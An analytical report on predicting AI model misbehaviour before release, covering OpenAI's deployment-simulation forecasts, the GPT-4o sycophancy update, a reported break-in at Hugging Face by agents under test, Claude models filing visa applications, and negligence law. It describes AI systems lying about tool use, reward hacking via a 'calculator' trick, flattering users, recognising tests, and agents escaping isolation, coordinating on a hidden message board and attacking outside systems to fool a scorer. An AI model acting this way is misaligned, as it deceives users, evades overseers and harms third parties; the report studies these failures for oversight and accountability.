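The simulation stops after one reply, so OpenAI doesn't have to guess what the user would have written next. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns and found no meaningful improvement. Using the same grader before and after release makes the comparison fair, but the grader's mistakes then affect both the forecast and the later figure. The two could match closely even if the grader missed half of the bad replies each time.

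The study covered about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026. The researchers used GPT-5 only as a starting point and forecast the behaviour of the other three. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, making 60 forecasts in all. Eleven categories concern disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. Most of the others are forms of deception, such as inventing the results of a web search.

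None of the categories covers ordinary hallucinations. The closest category, "fabricated facts", counts only replies that present something as true when the model's reasoning indicates it is false. The method could be used for ordinary hallucinations too, but OpenAI's system cards test for those on conversations that users had flagged as containing mistakes, which are much harder than average. The study also left out business accounts, conversations with file attachments, and products that other companies build on the models. Its results therefore don't show how well OpenAI could forecast errors in, for example, a law firm's research tool.

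### Will a behaviour become more or less common?

For a release decision, it is often enough to know whether a problem will grow. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's challenging prompts, which come from past conversations in which a model misbehaved. They could make this comparison for nine categories of disallowed content. In those categories, the real rate changed at least 1.5-fold in 13 cases across the three releases. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in seven (54%). Across all 20 categories, the simulation was right for 84% of changes of at least that size.

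Three of the six misses by the challenging prompts concerned extremism. Every model had a perfect score on the extremism prompts, so the test couldn't detect any change, although the real rate rose or fell at least 2.5-fold each time. The gap between the methods narrows when small changes are included, with the simulation correct on 20 of 27 changes and the challenging prompts on 16.

A developer can't use the 1.5-fold cutoff in advance, however, because it depends on what happened after release. But the developer can see before release how far a forecast differs from the current model's rate. For GPT-5.4, the difference was at least 1.5-fold in eight categories, and the real rate moved in the forecast direction in five of them. That is a lower share than 92%, though eight categories is a small sample.

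### The forecast of no change

Forecasting the rate is harder than forecasting the direction. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7 in 100,000. The largest errors were roughly ten times bigger.

Across all 60 forecasts, the correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Much of that comes from the large differences between categories. Some behaviours occur in one reply in 100,000 and others in one in 300, and the common ones tend to stay common from one model to the next. Calculated from the published figures for GPT-5.4 alone, the simulation's correlation is about 0.88. Assuming that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2 gives about 0.87.

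Williams and colleagues had registered a stricter comparison with this naive forecast. For each category they calculated a penalty,

−[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] / *N*

where *p* is the forecast rate, *N* is the number of real replies they graded and *K* is the number the grader flagged. The penalty is larger the less probable the forecast made the actual count. A forecaster does best on average by stating the rate it really expects.

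The simulation had a lower penalty than the naive forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average penalty was slightly higher. There was no statistical evidence that the simulation was better overall (p = 0.66). A few categories show why, with figures given as cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
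| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would become about three times as common, an increase the naive forecast missed. But the simulation was less accurate than the naive forecast on fabricated facts, by slightly more than it had been better on lying about tools, and it was also less accurate on calculator hacking.

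The naive forecast, which assumed no change, was hard to beat because GPT-5.4 behaved much like GPT-5.2 in many respects. The simulation came closer in only three of the nine categories where the rate changed by less than 1.5-fold, but in eight of the 11 where it changed by more. A developer that always assumed no change would have a respectable average score but miss every new problem, so the simulation can be worth running even when its average is no better.

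### Calculator hacking

The study's worst forecast was for calculator hacking, which is also its best evidence that simulation can reveal something new. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, which used its web browsing tool to do sums while acting as though it had carried out a search. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, which means earning a reward in training without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The answer may be right, but the user is misled about where it came from.

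Nobody was tracking this behaviour before GPT-5.1's release. Williams and colleagues later simulated that release and found that their automated audit would have revealed the behaviour. The people who wrote the GPT-5 conversations hadn't asked for anything like it, so it must have come from the new model. The audit's result is encouraging because the methods for estimating rare failures require someone to name the failure first.

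Calculator hacking is also a single case, found in hindsight, and the behaviour was fairly common. The audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new type of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues calculate that it would have found any type occurring in more than about one reply in 35,000. They assume that the audit catches every behaviour that appears at least ten times in the sample, but they have little evidence for this beyond calculator hacking.

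The simulation-based forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies. The actual figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The forecast implied that the problem would almost disappear, but it became three times as common.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because people use the new model differently, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model runs. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues waited until GPT-5.4 was in use and then simulated it again on its own conversations with users. Any difference between that simulation and GPT-5.4's real behaviour had to come from the simulated conditions. The difference between the simulations on old and new conversations measured the effect of changes in use.

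The simulated conditions caused most of the largest errors, including most of the error on calculator hacking. Without this source of error, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was the software they used to generate replies, which differed from the software that runs ChatGPT. They have since fixed this. If they are right, later forecasts should be considerably better. However, the two kinds of error sometimes cancel, so fixing one can make a particular forecast worse.

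Forecast errors caused by changes in how people use the models will be harder to fix. Misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Williams and colleagues think sampling only the most recent conversations would help. But it wouldn't prepare a developer for a model with a major new ability, because people can't have used the old model for things it couldn't do.

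OpenAI registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release, the team made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, one day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The published figures use the April forecasts. Registering them before seeing the results protects against adjusting a forecast to fit, but the April forecasts don't show what OpenAI could have told the public on release day. The March forecasts did not significantly outperform either the naive forecast or the challenging prompts.

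Williams and colleagues found two mistakes in their own figures, and correcting them made both rival methods look stronger. The April forecasts still beat the challenging prompts on rates (p = 0.047), but the team cautions against treating that result as confirmation because it found and corrected the mistakes after seeing the outcomes.

### Can the model tell?

The case for replaying real conversations is strongest on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked it to say which came from tests. It identified between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts from each type of ordinary test, which were recognisable by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". It labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, close to the 5.38% of real conversations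 it mislabelled. In most of those real conversations, people were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

Recognising a test when asked is easier than noticing one unprompted, so the researchers also searched the model's reasoning for remarks that someone was testing its alignment. These appeared in 0.018% of real conversations, and in between 1.2% and 26.8% of the transcripts from two groups of alignment tests. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that such awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment tests.

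Newer models may be more likely to recognize that they are being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation based on coding tasks by its own staff. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original work. The original figure comes from a mixture of models, so some of the difference may be due to Astra itself. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model seemed aware of a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, but this exclusion can only catch suspicions that a model mentions in its reasoning.

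Coding work is also harder to simulate than conversation. A coding agent reads files, runs programs and sends requests to other computers, and an unreleased model with access to the real systems could do the damage the test is meant to predict. OpenAI instead has another model generate the systems' responses. In an early version, a judge shown a real and a simulated ending mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. Giving the simulator a copy of the code, the original transcript, examples of past responses and read-only access to some services raised this to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The figure for Astra was 42.6%.

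### What outsiders can do

OpenAI's conversations are private, so outsiders can't repeat the study. WildChat, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, is a partial substitute. Its users agreed to publication in return for free use of ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models. The average forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Someone using WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave more in a given category would have been right 63.9% of the time.

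In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that GPT-5.1 engaged in calculator hacking about as often in replays of old WildChat conversations as in real use. An independent auditor with access to the model and a reason to examine its tool use could therefore have discovered the behaviour without any of OpenAI's data.

Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for deceptive behaviours only slightly, though forecasts of concealed uncertainty became about three times worse. The bigger problem is that WildChat is mostly short chats. Forecasts were much less accurate for behaviours connected with longer tasks and tools, where people's use of AI has changed most since 2024.

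Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, which no developer can do with its own private data. An OpenAI model judged the replies, and Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that it may have favoured other OpenAI models. Their ranking agreed closely with one from Anthropic's automated auditing tool for the 11 models in both. That makes blatant favouritism less likely, but the rankings could also agree because both methods detect the same common faults.

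### One failure in ten million

Suppose a model does something catastrophic in one conversation in ten million. The chance that it happens at least once in a million replays is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%.

By the rule of three, a developer would need about 30 million replays for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a behavior that occurs once in 10 million replies, and the audit would still have to detect that reply. OpenAI doesn't expect its current method to measure anything rarer than about one message in 200,000.

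The methods for estimating rare failures from smaller samples might extend this range, but OpenAI still uses adversarial testing for rare and severe harms, and simulation to predict the more common ones.

### Publishing forecasts and scoring them

In April 2024, Chan's *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, proposed testing how well developers can predict what their models will do. A regulator would write new tests, describe them to the developer, and ask it to predict, without running them, which ones its model would pass. If the predictions were little better than chance, the regulator would have reason to doubt the developer's other claims about the model, and might demand more testing, closer monitoring or a delay. Chan credits an earlier blog post with a brief version of this proposal.

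Since underestimates are the more dangerous error, a regulator might penalise them more heavily, but developers would then have an incentive to exaggerate every danger. Chan suggests also judging the reasoning behind each prediction, or penalising developers who consistently overestimate. Chan also suggests comparing the developer's predictions with those of people who know only basic facts about the model, such as its size. OpenAI similarly compared its predictions with the forecast of no change. Without such a comparison, a correlation of 0.91 would seem more impressive than it is.

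Chan also raises the objection that a developer unsure about its model could run more tests instead of predicting anything. That may be enough for a release decision. But more tests of the same sort wouldn't have revealed the difference between OpenAI's simulation software and the real ChatGPT, which the researchers found by comparing a forecast with what happened. *Ban development of unpredictable powerful models?* goes further than Chan and suggests that developers might have to pass a prediction test at regular points during training to continue.

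Several of OpenAI's 2026 system cards contain such forecasts. The GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 cards gave estimated rates of disallowed content in ordinary use, and the GPT-5.5 card described the method as experimental and its biases as sometimes significant. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) made more specific predictions about GPT-5.6 Sol, for example that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and that cases of the model claiming to have finished work it hadn't done would fall by about 30%. These figures are for the model without its filters, which should stop some of the bad replies from reaching users. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5.6*, welcomed the move from challenging prompts to ordinary use but complained that many of the measurements can't be compared with those in earlier cards.

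The harassment forecasts illustrate his complaint. OpenAI forecast 56 violations per 100,000 replies in the GPT-5.5 card and 8.6 in the GPT-5.6 card, a more than sixfold drop. But when it simulated both models with the same method, it found no significant difference in harassment, so most of the drop probably comes from changes in the measurement rather than from a better model. OpenAI now bases its predictions on such side-by-side simulations, in which errors common to both models tend to cancel.

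The closest thing in these cards to a forecast checked against actual use concerns OpenAI's own staff. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take serious unauthorised actions in coding work, such as deleting data without asking. OpenAI then saw an increase of similar size in its monitoring of internal use. Some of the replayed tasks came from staff already using a near-final version, which made the forecast easier. The simulation predicted fewer serious actions for GPT-6 Astra than for Sol, with OpenAI's monitor flagging 34 by Astra and 73 by Sol in 54,218 replayed coding tasks.

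OpenAI never scored the public forecasts for GPT-5.5. By the time the GPT-5.6 card appeared in July, it had changed its simulation so much that it considered a fair comparison infeasible. It promised to prioritize such comparisons in future cards. To keep that promise, it will have to preserve each forecast's grader and sampling rules until it has measured the released model with them, even if it has a better method by then.

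## Were the failures that surprised developers unforeseeable?

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An OpenAI spokesperson called it "an unprecedented incident", according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). A month later, OpenAI reported that some of its staff had seen signs of the behaviour in late May. The break-in may have been foreseeable, even though it clearly surprised OpenAI's leaders.

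A failure that surprises a developer or the public can have any of four histories:

- Nobody could have foreseen the harm.
- People could have foreseen it, but the developer didn't test for it.
- Testers or other staff saw signs of it, but the developer didn't act on them.
- The developer expected it and went ahead anyway.

More testing helps only when the developer failed to look for something it could have foreseen. If staff saw the problem but the company didn't act, it needs clearer rules about who can stop a release or a test. When a developer knowingly accepts a harm, as OpenAI does when it releases models it knows will hallucinate, people can argue about whether the benefits outweigh the harm and whether those harmed had any say. If nobody could have foreseen the harm, the developer can only try to notice it quickly. Emergent misalignment may be one such case, at least in its details.

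### Harm lists from 2021

Researchers were listing the harms of language models well before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, published in March 2021 by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, warned about biased training data, environmental costs, and fluent text in which readers find a meaning nobody intended. That December, Laura Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, described 21 risks in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*.

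Scoring these lists properly would require matching every item against incident databases up to the end of 2026 and looking for recorded harms that match no item. If the databases took their categories from the same lists, the match would look better than it was. A few well-documented harms allow a rougher comparison with Weidinger's list.

| Risk described in 2021 | What happened later |
|---|---|
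| False information that causes harm in medicine or law | Over 2,000 court decisions concerned invented material in filings |
| Cheaper and more effective disinformation | Anthropic found influence operations using its models |
| Fraud and targeted manipulation | Fraudsters used AI to run a network of fake dating apps |
| Help with code for cyberattacks | A suspected state-sponsored group let AI carry out much of an attack |
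| Users treating a chatbot as human and relying on it too much | Families sued chatbot companies over deaths that followed long emotional conversations |

Researchers had reason to expect emotional dependence on chatbots before mass use revealed it. Joseph Weizenbaum noticed in the 1960s that people confided in ELIZA, his very simple chatbot, and Weidinger and colleagues warned that people who think of a chatbot as human may trust it too much. Few researchers followed this up. *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (Domínguez Hernández, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 167 papers and sorted their risks into 14 categories. Many of the papers dealt with bias and discrimination, but few focused mainly on overdependence. The newest papers dated from October 2023, so dependence was still a minor research topic almost a year after ChatGPT's launch.

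Neither list from 2021 includes a model that breaks into outside systems while its developer is testing it, but other researchers had seen simpler versions of the underlying behaviour. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a program from about a decade earlier that learned to play a boat-racing game but kept hitting the same targets for points instead of finishing the race. This behaviour is called reward hacking, and OpenAI considers it a main cause of the Hugging Face incident.

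### Does a long list count as a prediction?

A forecaster can avoid missing any harm by listing every possible one. Weidinger and colleagues did more than list harms. They explained how each could come about, but they didn't estimate how often it would. Suppose a developer using their list can run only five new tests. If it picks five of the 21 risks at random, it has a 24% chance of testing for any particular one. To choose better, it needs to know which risks are more likely or more serious.

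Experts disagreed about which harms to prioritize. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues complained that governance debates overemphasized catastrophic risks, for which they considered the research scant, and neglected harms that people were already suffering. A developer that took this advice would have been more likely to look for discrimination, and perhaps overdependence, than for agents that escape from tests. Later events gave both sides some support. The best-known bad release of 2025 was a chatbot that flattered people, an everyday harm. The Hugging Face incident was far from a catastrophe, but OpenAI considers it evidence that people could lose control of current models.

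A list of harms can show that a harm was conceivable even if it gives no rates. Once a widely read paper has described a harm, a developer can't plausibly claim that nobody could have thought of it, though the developer can fairly reply that it had 20 others to consider.

A list also deserves more credit if its items are specific enough to suggest a precaution. For example, "Users may rely too much on a chatbot they think of as human" suggests grading the model's replies to messages from upset or lonely people.

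### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

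OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update made ChatGPT more sycophantic. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial by itself, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. That interaction would have been hard to predict from the separate results, but OpenAI could still have tested the combined model for sycophancy.

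OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. OpenAI researchers were also studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but the company had not yet made that work part of its pre-release checks. The failure was therefore mainly one that a developer could have foreseen but didn't test for.

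OpenAI also had a faint warning from some expert testers, who said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. The standard test results looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI released it because of the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

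The trial with users was a poor check for flattery. OpenAI judged such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had just trained the model to earn good ratings. People often like flattery, so a model that learned during training to flatter them would tend to get good ratings in the trial too. The testers' impressions were vaguer but more independent evidence.

Even a sycophancy test might not have stopped the release. OpenAI's safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and it used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to decide whether to launch. It has since promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions.

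By Sunday 27 April, two days after the rollout finished, OpenAI could see from real use that the model was not behaving as it wanted. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about a day. OpenAI concludes that it can't predict every issue and that real use helps it spot subtle changes in style. That is surely true in general, but it's a weak defence here, because the company had already written down that its models shouldn't behave this way.

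### The Hugging Face incident

The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were being tested on how well they could find and exploit software flaws. They worked as agents that could run programs and use other tools. OpenAI had left off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied on isolating the agents from the internet and from one another, but the agents got past these barriers. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

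Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack, mainly to look for clues about how the test's automated scorer worked so they could trick it.

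Many of these agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI counted 198 tasks, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved. They made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents were also trying to get around a check that OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make, so the attack could not have improved their results.

OpenAI's technical report and Sabin (2026), *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, both give the dates of the warnings.

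| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents in a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
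| 4–5 July | The agents' activity knocked out an internal service, and responders found that agents had taken control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the service, closed the known gaps and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again | OpenAI did not detect it |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face | OpenAI did not detect it |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led to an investigation | OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in and told Hugging Face |

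Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's security staff evidently did not know that the intruder was their own software.

Parts of this incident fit three of the four histories. OpenAI knew about reward hacking and had tools that searched models' written reasoning for it. It used these tools on many training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on these tests. It had also knowingly accepted some of the risk by leaving safeguards off. OpenAI later found that adding the instructions and software that surround the public ChatGPT made models more than 100 times less likely to attack the infrastructure around them. Leaving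 these out was a reasonable way to measure ability as long as the tests stayed isolated, but it made OpenAI rely heavily on that isolation.

The events of late May, 27 June and 5 July were warnings that OpenAI didn't act on, or acted on too narrowly. Stopping the test on 27 June probably wouldn't have prevented the break-in by itself. OpenAI interrupted its testing in early July and closed the gaps it had found, but agents were back on the internet about a day after the work resumed. The responders had treated the episode as a software fault and repaired the software, but the agents still had impossible tasks and a tendency to look for ways around them. A pause would have helped only if OpenAI had used it to find out why the agents were behaving like this.

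The best argument that any of it was unforeseeable is based on how the agents worked together. They divided up the work, took on one another's goals and achieved things that Wijk and colleagues think no single agent could have. OpenAI believes this resulted from training agents to cooperate on shared tasks. Few people would have predicted an attack by 700 agents, but by July it was not new for agents to use message boards. Staff had seen an agent use one in May, and responders saw agents using one again in June.

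Other developers had similar failures. Sabin reports that Meta disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during testing. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which describes how it reviewed transcripts of past tests and found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The evidence was already in the transcripts before the review. "Seen in testing" may therefore mean that a failure was recorded but that no one has read the record.

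### Twenty visa applications

In October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, a report on actions Claude models had taken without permission. In one type of case, a model submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic did not name the organisations involved, but Gold (2026) reports in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that a State Department spokesman said a model under test had submitted visa applications.

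The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete applications, one in May and 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). The department had not processed any of them when they came to light. Anthropic considers the episode much less serious than the break-ins it reported in July. By the OECD's definitions, the episode is probably closer to a near miss than an incident.

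The May application was harder to foresee than the August ones. In May, Anthropic could have known that a model may improvise when its task breaks, but a form-filling exercise must have looked harmless. But on 30 July, the company announced that its models had reached real systems from inside hacking tests. It would have been natural to check other hacking tests first, but a form-filling exercise needs much the same precaution, which is making sure that a model working on a copy of something can't reach the original.

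If Anthropic knew about the May application by August, it failed to act on a warning before the next 19 applications. If it discovered all 20 together, it failed to look for something it could have foreseen. Late discovery is plausible, since Hoefer describes another episode in which a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July and Anthropic didn't detect it until late September.

Both the visa applications and the Hugging Face break-in happened before the models responsible were publicly released, and OpenAI never planned to release its research model. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* quotes Anthropic's explanation that companies test models before release because they don't yet know what the models can do. That uncertainty is a good reason both to test and to treat the test itself as hazardous. An agent that can reach the internet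 can affect strangers whether or not it has been released, so rules that applied only after release would not have covered either event.

### Did the warning stand out at the time?

People who know how something ended tend to overestimate how predictable it was. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a little-known nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas and judge how likely each possible outcome had been. Those he told the outcome rated it more likely than others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. Anyone who reads OpenAI's timeline today has the same difficulty, because it lists the warnings that came before the break-in and leaves out the alerts that came to nothing.

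A simple calculation shows why those other alerts matter. Let *p* be the chance that an alert will lead to serious harm if nobody intervenes, *H* the cost of that harm, and *C* the cost of pausing the test. If a pause would prevent the harm, it is worthwhile when

*p* × *H* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*H*.

Suppose a pause costs $50,000 and a break-in costs $10 million. Pausing is then worthwhile if the chance of a break-in is above 0.5%. If a company gets 400 alerts a year and one leads to a break-in, the chance per alert is 0.25%, so pausing for every alert would be too expensive. But suppose responders look into all 400 and confirm that agents crossed a boundary in ten cases, including the one that leads to the break-in. For those ten, the chance is 10%, or 20 times the threshold.

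These figures are invented, but the alert of 27 June resembled one of the ten more than one of the 400. Responders had already investigated it and found agents using a message board that nobody had set up for them, so the decision to continue looks poor even without hindsight. A confident judgment would also require knowing how many similar findings had ended harmlessly and whether the on-call staff had heard about the observations in May. Outsiders have little evidence on either point. Wijk and colleagues did not examine how OpenAI handled the warnings, and *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticizes the company's report for including essentially none of its employees' reasoning.

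OpenAI's two accounts differ slightly on this. In its technical report, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have" prompted an earlier response, but in a summary published the same day it wrote "should have". The summary's wording amounts to an admission that OpenAI fell short of a standard, not just that an earlier response was possible, though both accounts attribute the judgement to hindsight.

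Outside reviewers could test the decision more fairly by hiding it among others, as Betley's team hid its results in the survey on emergent misalignment. A reviewer could collect 50 case files from different companies, including the 27 June file as it stood that day, and ask experienced responders which tests they would have stopped. If nearly all of them would have stopped that test and only a few of the others, the warning stood out. If they would have stopped 30 of the 50, this case was not especially alarming, though the companies may have been too reluctant to stop tests in general.

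Hindsight is less of a problem with documents written before the event. The testers' feeling that GPT-4o was slightly off may seem more significant now than it did in April 2025, particularly if they had said similar things about earlier updates that turned out well. But the Model Spec already had a rule against sycophancy, and anyone could have compared it with the company's list of tests the day before release and seen that no test covered sycophancy.

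Hindsight can also make a safeguard look better than it was. OpenAI believes that the system it was using in August to monitor models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But by then OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring of this sort of behaviour, so the tools it had in June might have caught less.

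Since the incident, OpenAI has set a rule that responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also deciding which behaviours staff must escalate, and its examples include unauthorised coordination between agents, which responders found on 27 June. With a rule like this, the person on call doesn't have to guess how an odd event will end, and later reviewers can judge the response against a standard set beforehand. But OpenAI chose these examples after an incident that involved them, and it acknowledges that the next incident may look different.

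## When does the law treat a harm as foreseeable, and who pays?

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI judged for itself that early signals should have prompted a faster response. When an injured person sues, a court decides what the company should have done, and the company may have to pay damages if it failed to do that. In the United States, Britain and other common-law countries, the usual claim is negligence, a failure to take reasonable care.

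### Four things to prove

Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit by the parents of a woman who died in 2026. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive. To win such a case in negligence, a family would have to prove four things:

1. The company owed its users a duty of care.
2. It breached that duty, for example by releasing the chatbot without testing its advice on medicines.
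3. The breach caused the death, and the connection between them is close enough for the company to be responsible.
4. The family or the user suffered damage that the law compensates.

In negligence law, foreseeability matters to duty, breach and causation. Rane (2026), in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, associates it mainly with causation, where it spares people from paying for freak consequences of their actions. In *Tarasoff* (1976), California's Supreme Court gave it a larger role in deciding duty, ruling that therapists whose patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. Foreseeability also affects breach, because people can't reasonably be expected to guard against a danger that no one could have anticipated.

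Courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it came about. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole in Edinburgh. A lamp fell in while two boys were playing there, and the resulting explosion burned one of them badly. The House of Lords ruled for the boy because a burn from the lamp was foreseeable, even though the explosion was not.

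A plaintiff normally needs to show that the defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred. Whether the defendant could have foreseen how often it would occur helps to establish how much care was reasonable. The plaintiff doesn't need to show that the defendant could have foreseen the specific incident. A developer that knows its model sometimes gives wrong advice about medicines can't escape liability just because nobody could have predicted what it would tell a particular patient.

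The two sides can still disagree about how broadly to define the kind of harm. Rane discusses a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian because its software did not allow for jaywalking. She then imagines a narrower fault, such as a failure to recognise red-haired jaywalkers. Almost any accident is unforeseeable when described in that much detail, but anyone who puts a car on the road should expect jaywalkers.

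OpenAI describes the harm narrowly in its defence against a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it had no way of knowing the gunman's plans and no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped him. The first argument, that OpenAI could not foresee this particular shooting, would be weak against a claim about bad medical advice. It is stronger here because courts are more reluctant to hold a company responsible for someone else's deliberate crime, and often require more specific warning signs.

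Some legal scholars, known as realists, suspect that judges first decide who deserves blame and then call the harm foreseeable. Rane cites research in which people rated a harm as more foreseeable when the victim was vulnerable, such as a child. Several of the chatbot suits concern teenagers, so jurors may lean towards finding the harm foreseeable even without the added effect of hindsight.

### One harm under three rules

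Suppose a medical chatbot has a 1% chance this year of causing a harm worth $1 million, and its developer could prevent the harm with a filter costing $5,000. The American judge Learned Hand proposed a test for such cases in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm without it and *L* is the size of the loss. Here *P* × *L* is $10,000, so a developer that saves $5,000 by leaving out the filter is negligent.

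Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm however careful it was. It would still buy the filter, because the $5,000 price is less than the $10,000 it would otherwise expect to pay. The rules differ more when a precaution is imperfect, because someone must bear the remaining loss. If the filter only cuts the chance of harm from 1% to 0.2%, it is still worth buying because it reduces the expected loss by $8,000, but an expected loss of $2,000 remains.

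| Rule | Developer's expected cost without the filter | Developer's expected cost with it | Expected loss left with victims if it buys the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $10,000 | $5,000 | $2,000 |
| Strict liability | $10,000 | $7,000 | $0 |
| Design defect (risks against benefits) | $10,000 | $5,000 | $2,000 |
| Design defect (consumer expectations) | $10,000 | $5,000 to $7,000 | $0 to $2,000 |

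Product liability, which covers the last two rows, is called strict but often works like negligence. It is strictest for manufacturing defects, where one item, such as a cracked bottle, differs from the intended design. That category fits language models badly because every copy has the same weights, and an occasional bad answer is part of how the model works. Plaintiffs therefore mostly allege a defective design or a failure to warn.

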